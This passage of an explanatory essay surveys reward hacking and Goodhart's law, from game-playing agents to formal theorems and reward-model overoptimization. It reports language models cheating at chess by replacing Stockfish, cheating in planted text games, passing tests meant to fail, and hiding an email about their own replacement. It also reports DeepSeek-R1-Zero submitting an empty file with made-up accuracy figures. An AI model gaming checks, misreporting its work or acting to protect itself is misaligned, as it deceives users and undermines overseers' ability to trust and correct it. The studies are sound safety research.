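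The team therefore used reward shaping. Winning gave each hero 5 points, destroying a barracks gave 6, and each unit of gold gave 0.006, so 1,000 gold was worth more than winning. In principle, this could lead to the boat's mistake. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a small strategy game for research, has a similar reward, with 10 points for winning and 4 for each combat unit produced, so three units earn more than a victory. Its designers acknowledge that an agent can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. They chose not to make the bonus for winning very large because big rewards reportedly make learning worse. That is a practical obstacle to fixing the invented boat with a finishing bonus of 612 points.

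OpenAI Five doesn't seem to have learned to collect intermediate rewards at the expense of winning, and two adjustments probably helped. The first subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so neither team gained reward if both gathered gold at the same rate. A team far ahead could still gain reward by gathering gold while it put off the win.

The second adjustment limits that. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

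0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. By minute 45 the factor is 0.1, so 1,000 gold is worth 0.6 points against 5 for the win. They introduced the factor for another reason: heroes grow so powerful that late play would otherwise have dominated learning. Pushing the agents to finish the game was a side effect, if a useful one.

They also trained a version on the result alone, with a much longer horizon of about an hour. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with about 105 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It learned far more slowly and played the early game less well. The shaped rewards therefore sped up learning, but training on the result alone was possible for anyone willing to accept slower progress.

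OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it, and it won 99.4 per cent of them, counting games that people abandoned. Only 29 teams beat it. This record is less reassuring than it once seemed, because people had played KataGo for years before a trained adversary found its weaknesses.

DeepMind added measures for fairness and exploration to AlphaStar (2019). The agent first learned to imitate recorded human games. Its designers then rewarded it for winning, but also kept its behaviour close to the imitating version and gave it extra reward for following openings that people had used. Most sequences of actions in the game are hopeless, so this kept the search near strategies that work.

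AlphaStar's designers capped its speed at 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, after an earlier version drew complaints for bursts of clicks that no human could match. The bursts won games within the rules, but the designers gave them up because they wanted to beat people at strategy. OpenAI Five had a comparable limit, partly because its team wanted its reactions closer to human speed. It reacted to surprises in 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a person in laboratory tests.

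Sony's racing program Gran Turismo Sophy (2022) is the clearest case of a reward that covers conduct. Drivers are supposed to race without barging each other off the track, but the sport's etiquette is loosely defined and depends on a steward's judgement. Sophy's designers rewarded progress around the course and subtracted points for several kinds of contact, including unsporting collisions. Without those penalties, the program would be rewarded for gaining a place by ramming a rival.

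It is harder to set such a penalty than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ramming gains a car 3 points on average. A clean attempt to overtake gains 2 points and causes accidental contact one time in five. A penalty of c points per collision stops the ramming if c is above 3, and still leaves overtaking worthwhile if

2 − 0.2c > 0

that is, if c is below 10. Any value in between works. In a tight corner where four attempts in five end in contact, the second condition becomes 2 − 0.8c > 0, so c must be below 2.5. Then no single value will do, and the car either rams its rivals or never tries to pass. A penalty that depends on who was at fault gets round this, but somebody has to write down what fault means. Sophy went on to beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players.

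In all three projects the designers kept the final strategies. People who knew the game well had shaped those strategies through the additions and restrictions they chose, so the strategies are weak evidence of what an unrestricted search for wins would have produced.

### Language models told to win

AlphaZero could beat Stockfish only by playing chess. Hasegawa-Johnson also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers told language models to beat Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models replaced Stockfish with a weaker copy, some overwrote the board, and some started a second Stockfish to suggest moves. Models without extended reasoning cheated only when the researchers prompted them to.

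Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a set of games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena to measure this kind of behaviour. They took existing text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and gave the model a simulated file system in which they had planted ways to cheat. One was a file containing the answer. Another was a bug visible in the game's source code, such as one that made Wordle fill out guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or write text that the opponent would see. Because the researchers had planted each cheat, software could detect its use without anyone needing to judge the model's intentions.

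Three puzzles got harder in five steps. Wordle went from six guesses to two, the Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle from 5 random shuffles to 50. Five models played each version ten times. For most models and puzzles, cheating became steadily more common as difficulty rose. In one Wordle run with two guesses, a model read the game's code, noticed a bug with short words and planned to use it, then found a file with the answer and entered that instead.

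Other results from the same games help to explain the pattern:

- When the cheat was harder to find, models cheated less. Two of them always opened the answer file when the prompt gave its location, and never did when they had to look for it.
- Forbidding cheating explicitly reduced it for every model but didn't eliminate it.
- In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.
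- Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under such pressure.

The first result and the effect of difficulty are what we would expect from a player that weighs an honest attempt against a shortcut. The last result fits badly, since higher stakes should make the shortcut more tempting. A model that merely looks for help when stuck would also cheat more on hard puzzles. Roth and colleagues cite written reasoning in which models call their own plan a cheat, but accept that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity.

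The test counted reading the answer file as cheating, although the standard prompts told the model it had access to the files and did not forbid opening any. A person given a puzzle book with the solutions at the back would probably know not to look, which is roughly the researchers' point. Still, some of these cases are closer to a misunderstanding of the rules than to the Stockfish swap.

Across the whole set, twelve models cheated in 17 per cent of runs on average, from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They used planted bugs most often, in 35 per cent of the runs that offered them, and tampered with the opponent's input least often, in 4 per cent. These rates come from games that deliberately included a way to cheat, so they don't measure how often the models cheat on ordinary work.

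Unlike in all the earlier cases, nobody trained these models on the games they played. The models had habits from earlier training, and the researchers told them in words to win. The experiment therefore can't show that a reward for winning teaches an agent to cheat, but it does show that an instruction to win, given to a capable system with access to more than the game, leaves out much of what the person giving it meant.

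### Sorting the cases

| Case | Was the reward the real aim? | Did the designers keep the strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, with enthusiasm |
| Box surfing in hide-and-seek | No, they wanted skills that matter to people | Published it and also called it unwanted |
| Tic-tac-toe crash | Doubtful, since the contest was presumably about play | Not recorded |
| KataGo's adversaries | Yes, for the attackers | Yes, while KataGo's developers trained against it |
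| OpenAI Five | Only in part, because of the shaped rewards | Yes |
| AlphaStar | Mostly, with extra reward for human-like openings | Yes, after capping its speed |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Only with the penalties for contact | Yes |
| Language models in text games | No, the testers wanted fair wins | No, they counted it as cheating |

Among agents rewarded for winning, board-game programs have behaved best, as much because their actions are restricted as because of their reward. The language models that swapped out Stockfish were trying to win at chess, as AlphaZero was, but they could act on the computer running the game, while AlphaZero could only make legal moves. Nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in a physics simulator or on an ordinary computer.

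The table doesn't show how often a reward for winning goes wrong, just as Krakovna's list didn't for points. But it supports the lesson from AlphaProof and MuZero that designers have welcomed strange strategies when they wanted exactly the result they rewarded and the agent could do nothing but play, though few tasks outside board games meet both conditions.

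## Whether pushing a proxy harder must damage the real goal

Outside board games, designers usually train on a proxy and have to decide how hard to optimize it. Optimizing almost any proxy could damage the real goal, but whether it does depends on what the agent can reach and when its training stops. Researchers have proved theorems about when harder optimization does damage, and have run experiments that tracked the real goal while an agent optimized the proxy.

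### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true objective.

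"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It gives some unequal plans the same score, but it never scores a worse plan above a better one.

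The ties are no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan is to clean only the attic every time, and another is to clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten. The first plan scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The second averages 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 on average to the owner. The proxy ranks the worse plan higher, so it is hackable.

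Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. When all randomised policies are allowed, the only exceptions are pairs of rewards that rank every policy in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

The reason is geometric. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The return is a weighted sum of these visit counts, with the rewards as weights:

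J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the count for action a in situation s. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with many dimensions, and each reward is a direction in that space. Randomised policies fill a solid region, so from any point inside it an agent can take a small step any way it likes. If the two rewards point in different directions, some of those steps go forwards along one and backwards along the other.

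The result can still hold when designers ignore policies that the agent would never learn. Skalse and colleagues considered only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and then only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Both sets contain a solid region of policies, however small, which is enough for the result to apply.

A finite list of policies, such as all policies that never randomise, is different. The policies are isolated points with gaps between them, so one can turn the proxy's direction slightly, until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Every reward then has at least one interesting unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the listed policies lie on a single line. The theorem is of limited use to a designer because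 it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the one in the code is safe.

The same 2026 paper extends the analysis to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Even if the reward is exact, the model may predict some consequences wrongly and so rank two policies in the opposite order to reality. A planner that relies on the model will then choose the worse policy. This possibility is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large continuous set of policies, and limiting it to a finite list no longer gives a general guarantee against the problem. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes keeping the planning horizon short and derives a length within which a relaxed version of safety holds.

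Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because a reward can count as hackable on account of a policy the agent would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle follow a policy that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that designers have usually avoided hacking in practice.

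*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if the agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the two definitions and also calls this one less strict. An agent that improves a great deal and then slips back a little has hacked its reward only in the strict sense. The looser definition is probably more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

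### Why the true objective rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain how Goodharting typically unfolds. The region of achievable visit counts has flat faces and corners. The corners are policies that never randomise, and every other policy is a blend of them. Training moves through this region in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until it reaches a face.

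In an invented two-dimensional example that can be checked by hand, the achievable behaviours are the points (x, y) in the triangle where x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 6. The true objective is x. The proxy is x + y, so it also rewards y, which is worthless. Training starts at (0, 0).

| Point | Proxy, x + y | True objective, x |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | 1 |
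| (0, 6) | 6 | 0 |

The fastest way to raise x + y is to increase both equally, so training moves along the diagonal until it reaches the limit 2x + y = 6 at (2, 2). It then moves along that limit, because each unit of x the agent gives up makes room for two units of y, a net gain of one on the proxy. Training ends at (0, 6), where the proxy is at its maximum and x is back to 0.

The proxy was equally wrong throughout, but rewarding y did no harm while there was slack, because y could grow without reducing x. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the true objective always rises on the first stretch if training starts inside the region and the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. In the triangle it is 45 degrees. The risk comes each time training reaches a face of the region and has to turn, because the new direction may lower the true objective.

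They also proved that this kind of climb has diminishing returns. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the diagonal but by only 0.45 along the edge. The late stages of training therefore change the agent's behaviour a lot for a small gain in score, and are also the most likely to damage the real goal.

### Stopping at the edge

Diminishing returns give designers something to watch for. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Designers should stop training at the first point where, for the next step,

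gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy's direction, √2 in the triangle. With θ at 45 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.71 × 1.41, which is 1. The diagonal passes the test, since 1.41 is above 1. The edge fails it, since 0.45 is below 1. Training stops at (2, 2) and keeps x at 2, where unchecked training would have lost all of it.

The rule works because a policy that moves a long way for little gain in the proxy must be moving almost at right angles to the proxy's direction. Some other reward within an angle θ of the proxy would then be falling. The designers don't know which of those rewards is the true one, so they stop before any of them can fall. Of the policies along the training path, the one where they stop has the highest worst-case true reward.

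Stopping early can sacrifice much of the true objective. Suppose that objective was x + 1.5y, only 11 degrees from the proxy, but the designers knew only that the angle was under 45 degrees. They would stop at (2, 2), worth 5, when continuing to (0, 6) would have been worth 9. With a bound of 15 degrees, the threshold would drop to 0.37 and the rule would have let training continue. Even when the true objective is x, stopping doesn't find the best behaviour available, (3, 0), because the path never reaches it.

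In experiments, the rule prevented Goodharting every time, but the agent lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also relies on θ being a correct bound. If the real angle is larger, the agent may do as badly as if it had never been stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or from occasional expert judgements of the true objective. The visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so the rule is far from usable on a modern language model.

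The same experiments give an estimate of how often Goodharting happens, which the lists of anecdotes could not. The team generated many small artificial worlds, including grids, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees and worlds with random connections. In each, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. Then they increased the pressure on each proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

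That percentage is a share of a known set of cases, but it applies only to this mixture of worlds and proxies. The rewards were random, and people don't write rewards that way. A careful designer's proxy may be closer to the true reward than most of these were, or its remaining errors may lie where an agent can exploit them. The team found that Goodharting was less severe in short-sighted agents, so the result also depends on the discount factor.

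### How bad the damage can get

In the triangle, x can't fall below 0, so the loss has a limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but tells a robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the robot's optimising settles, every attribute the person left out ends at its lowest possible value, because if a neglected attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still trade some of it for something that earns reward.

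They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. To represent limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

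Suppose diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy, start at 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, so a designer who checked early would see an improvement. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0.

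A loss like this becomes unlimited if two conditions hold. Each attribute must have diminishing returns, meaning that more of it adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whatever method the robot uses. Without diminishing returns, the harm can disappear. If the four attributes could be traded one for one and the designers valued only their sum, shifting everything into revenue would do them no harm.

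Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a robot that leaves the neglected attributes exactly as they were can only improve matters. So can a robot whose owner keeps changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the owner can react. If the robot may waste resources, the owner's safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once. Changing the proxy this way is a formal version of Silver and Sutton's plan to adjust the reward as the agent learns. The result assumes that the robot never interferes with the owner's changes, but Byrnes objects that a capable planner would.

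Damage can also come from rare, enormous errors in the score. Language-model developers often rely on the KL penalty described earlier to keep a model where its reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when that works. They wrote the proxy as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the chance of an error larger than t shrinks as t grows. If it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the error is heavy-tailed.

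Suppose a model raises its average score by 10 points by occasionally producing an answer that benefits from a freak scoring error. It would need one such answer in 100 if the error added 1,000 points, but only one in 10,000 if the error added 100,000.

| Chance of an error above t in the starting model | KL cost using errors of 1,000 | KL cost using errors of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | about 0.08 | about 0.001 |
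| e^(−t) (light tail) | about 10 | about 10 |

If the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty for favouring answers with large errors approaches zero as those errors grow. The model can then get an enormous average reward while behaving almost exactly as it did at the start, and so be no more useful than before. If the error is light-tailed, answers with extreme errors are so improbable at the start that favouring them incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the model better without limit.

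El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which one applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning the gap between the proxy and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises how a useful proxy becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

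Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models trained on human preferences. The scores mostly fell close to a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for the text that the larger model rated most highly. Using the best they found in 1 per cent of answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since many quantities in the real world are. A designer can rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward, as a game that gives +1 for a win does automatically.

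The reassuring half of the theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. In the triangle, y never exceeds 6, so there are no extreme scores, but x still falls to 0 because every gain in y along the edge reduces x. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that part of the earlier pattern reverses. In one constructed case with a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, the goal collapses faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The error's tail alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a proxy is safe.

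### Catastrophe as a theorem

The most alarming formal result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They compare a robot running an untrained network, which knows nothing and will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. The second robot understands the world perfectly and rearranges it to suit a meaningless goal. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two, which means the designers would have been better off with the untrained robot.

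Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. They measure this information in bits; a thousand choices between two answers, for instance, can supply at most a thousand bits. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They accept that most reward hacking so far has been benign and that designers can usually fix the objective.

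The proof covers an agent that knows its environment and picks the best policy for a fixed proxy. It also assumes that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal does much more harm than incompetence. Byrnes would accept that premise, but someone who expects laws and rival agents to keep such a system in check would not. The theorem makes the argument precise and shows how much information would defeat it, but a sceptic can still reject the same premise as before.

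A proxy can also be nearly right and still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example from Van Roy's notes, a toy world in which the agent stays at the halfway point forever.

None of these theorems gives the probability that a particular training run ends badly. Calculating it would require knowing which proxies designers tend to write, which path training takes through the possible policies, and how soon people notice a problem. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, like Marklund and colleagues, assume that optimisation runs to completion. Real training stops before then, and only experiments can show what has happened by that point.

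### Stronger agents in four simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with nine flawed proxies in total. The agent drives some of the cars in simulated traffic, sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays River Raid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and tracked the true reward as well as the proxy.

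| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | |
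| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth flying | No | |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Large networks learned to stop their car on the slip road and leave it there.

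Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars on the motorway travel at 28 metres per second while another car merges at an average of 20. The average speed is 27.6. If the merging car instead stops on the slip road, the other 20 speed up to 30 and the average rises to 28.6, even though one car is at zero. Stopping therefore gives a higher average speed, but it can make the average journey longer. Over 3 kilometres, the average journey takes 109 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, the other 20 take 100 seconds each, but if the stopped car waits out a ten-minute simulation and that wait counts as its journey time, the average is 124 seconds.

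In four of the nine cases, the networks switched abruptly from an acceptable strategy to a bad one once they reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it worries them because someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have expected it. The geometric account predicts something similar, since a small increase in optimization pressure can carry an agent round a corner to a quite different policy.

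In the cases the team tested, more training, finer control of the car and better information about infections had effects like those of larger networks. In River Raid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, but longer training on such a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A "no" in the table therefore means only that larger networks didn't lower the true reward.

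Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred, and that the correlation was usually lower in the trained agent than early in training. So checking that a proxy agrees with the real goal on ordinary behaviour is a weak test. They also built detectors that compared a new policy with a trusted one and flagged suspicious differences, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

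The researchers wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. They also wrote the true rewards, one of which is debatable. In the diabetes case, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the patient's total expected cost. A patient with good insurance might prefer the supposedly hacked treatment.

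In one case where the proxy worked, agents playing River Raid were rewarded for staying alive and for not shooting. Although this left out most of what scores points, larger networks got better game scores because they flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints. Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on.

### The curve for language models

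Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers commonly train these models on the scores of a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and called its scores the gold reward. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices and served as proxies.

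They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, set at 0 for the starting model, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

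R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α describes how well the proxy works at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. The team chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. It worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

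With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β) = 2, where the gold reward is 1. Choosing the best of about 150 answers reaches this peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 increases the distance to about 3.2, and the gold reward drops to about 0.66 even though the proxy score is higher.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. Larger reward models had a smaller β but nearly the same α. If β falls from half of α to a third, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

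Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers that lie outside the reward model's training examples. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers tend to be better may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain on the proxy would be a gain in gold reward, so the gold reward would never go down.

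*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that penalising KL divergence from the initial policy didn't improve the best gold reward available at a given distance. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the researchers suspect this result is sensitive to the training settings. They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh preferences and training a new reward model k times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises the final gold reward by βd log k, where d is the distance from the initial policy and β is a fitted coefficient. That counts in favour of repairing rewards during training, but they didn't run the experiment.

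Their formulas left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers and p is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit, so a larger KL budget is useless without more data to support it. With p at 1 per cent, the ceiling set by the data is about 2.5σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million. A thousand times as much data less than doubles it.

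The team tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and did better than the alternatives they tried. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This gives designers an early-stopping rule that doesn't require the angle θ, but the formula includes σ and p, which nobody knows exactly for real tasks.

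Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that a larger model did not over-optimise more. They trained language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one gained less from the training, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller one's. A likely explanation is that Pan's agents learned from scratch, so a bigger network could find a new strategy, whereas both language models started as competent imitators of people and searched close to where they began. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

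The gold reward also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they really want, so the experiments probably understate how severe the problem would be with human judges. Gao and colleagues add that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are. Later work with language-model agents tests that possibility more directly.

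## Whether language-model agents trained with rewards go after the score

The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were not capable enough to trick the reward model deliberately. Developers have since added far more reward training after imitation training. In one common kind, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program rewards it if it solves a maths problem correctly or if its code passes a set of tests. Each test runs the code on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works, and an agent that can edit files and run commands may find ways to pass them without writing such code.

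Whether language-model agents trained with rewards go after the score matters for Byrnes's argument, which mostly leaves language models out, and for Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't make an agent prefer reward to the task.

### Four pairs of models, before and after

One way to isolate the effect of reward training is to test a model before and after it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four before-and-after pairs of models that anyone can download. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want.

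| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the link to a rating page to friendly customers more often than to hostile ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose instruction file is empty |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a better email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding (easy and hard versions) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
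| Multiple choice, facts | Picking a wrong answer because the prompt says it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, conduct | Picking a bad action because it comes with a high reward |

Some of these are informative only with a comparison. An assistant might hide an email about rival software because the email is dull, so the researchers also sent a version that recommended a different Slack assistant. They counted only how much more often the model hid the email about its own replacement than the other version.

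In all four pairs, the version trained with rewards gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings, which included data entry, and 43 per cent in the others. With those rises, a model that started at 5 per cent everywhere would reach about 20 per cent in coding and 7 per cent elsewhere. All of the models had trained on maths and coding problems, so gaming rose most on the kind of work that training had rewarded. The smaller rise is in some ways more interesting, because probably nobody had rewarded these models for hiding an email.

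The pair with the 32 per cent rise probably understates the effect. Its "before" model had learned from reasoning written by two models already trained with rewards, so it may have picked up some of their habits. The smallest rise among the other pairs was 56 per cent.

However, part of the rise reflects greater skill rather than a greater readiness to cheat, because some of the "before" models could not get far enough in the harder settings, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the models were repeating tricks that had earned reward in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to tricks. Longer reasoning seems to explain little of the rise. All the models they tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher one, but the error bars overlapped for half of them, and two Claude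 models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

### Two siblings from DeepSeek

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share a design and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The agents used a command line for tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Every task has an honest solution, and software checks the record of the agent's actions for six kinds of shortcut.

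V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap appeared in all four families of task. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its work, noticed that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short.

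Thaman treats this as strong evidence but calls the comparison observational, because the two models share only their first stage of training. The examples of good answers used to train V3 may have taught it to avoid shortcuts that R1-Zero never learned to avoid. If so, some of the gap comes from those examples rather than from the effect of rewards on R1-Zero.

Reward training alone doesn't determine how often a model takes shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training includes reinforcement learning alongside other methods, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

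### A failed attempt to produce gaming

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to study gaming but had trouble producing it in models. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, ranging from adding a particular phrase in a comment to altering the checker's inputs. The group trained Qwen 3 models on these problems and varied the feedback, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run the measure of gaming rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that rise came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

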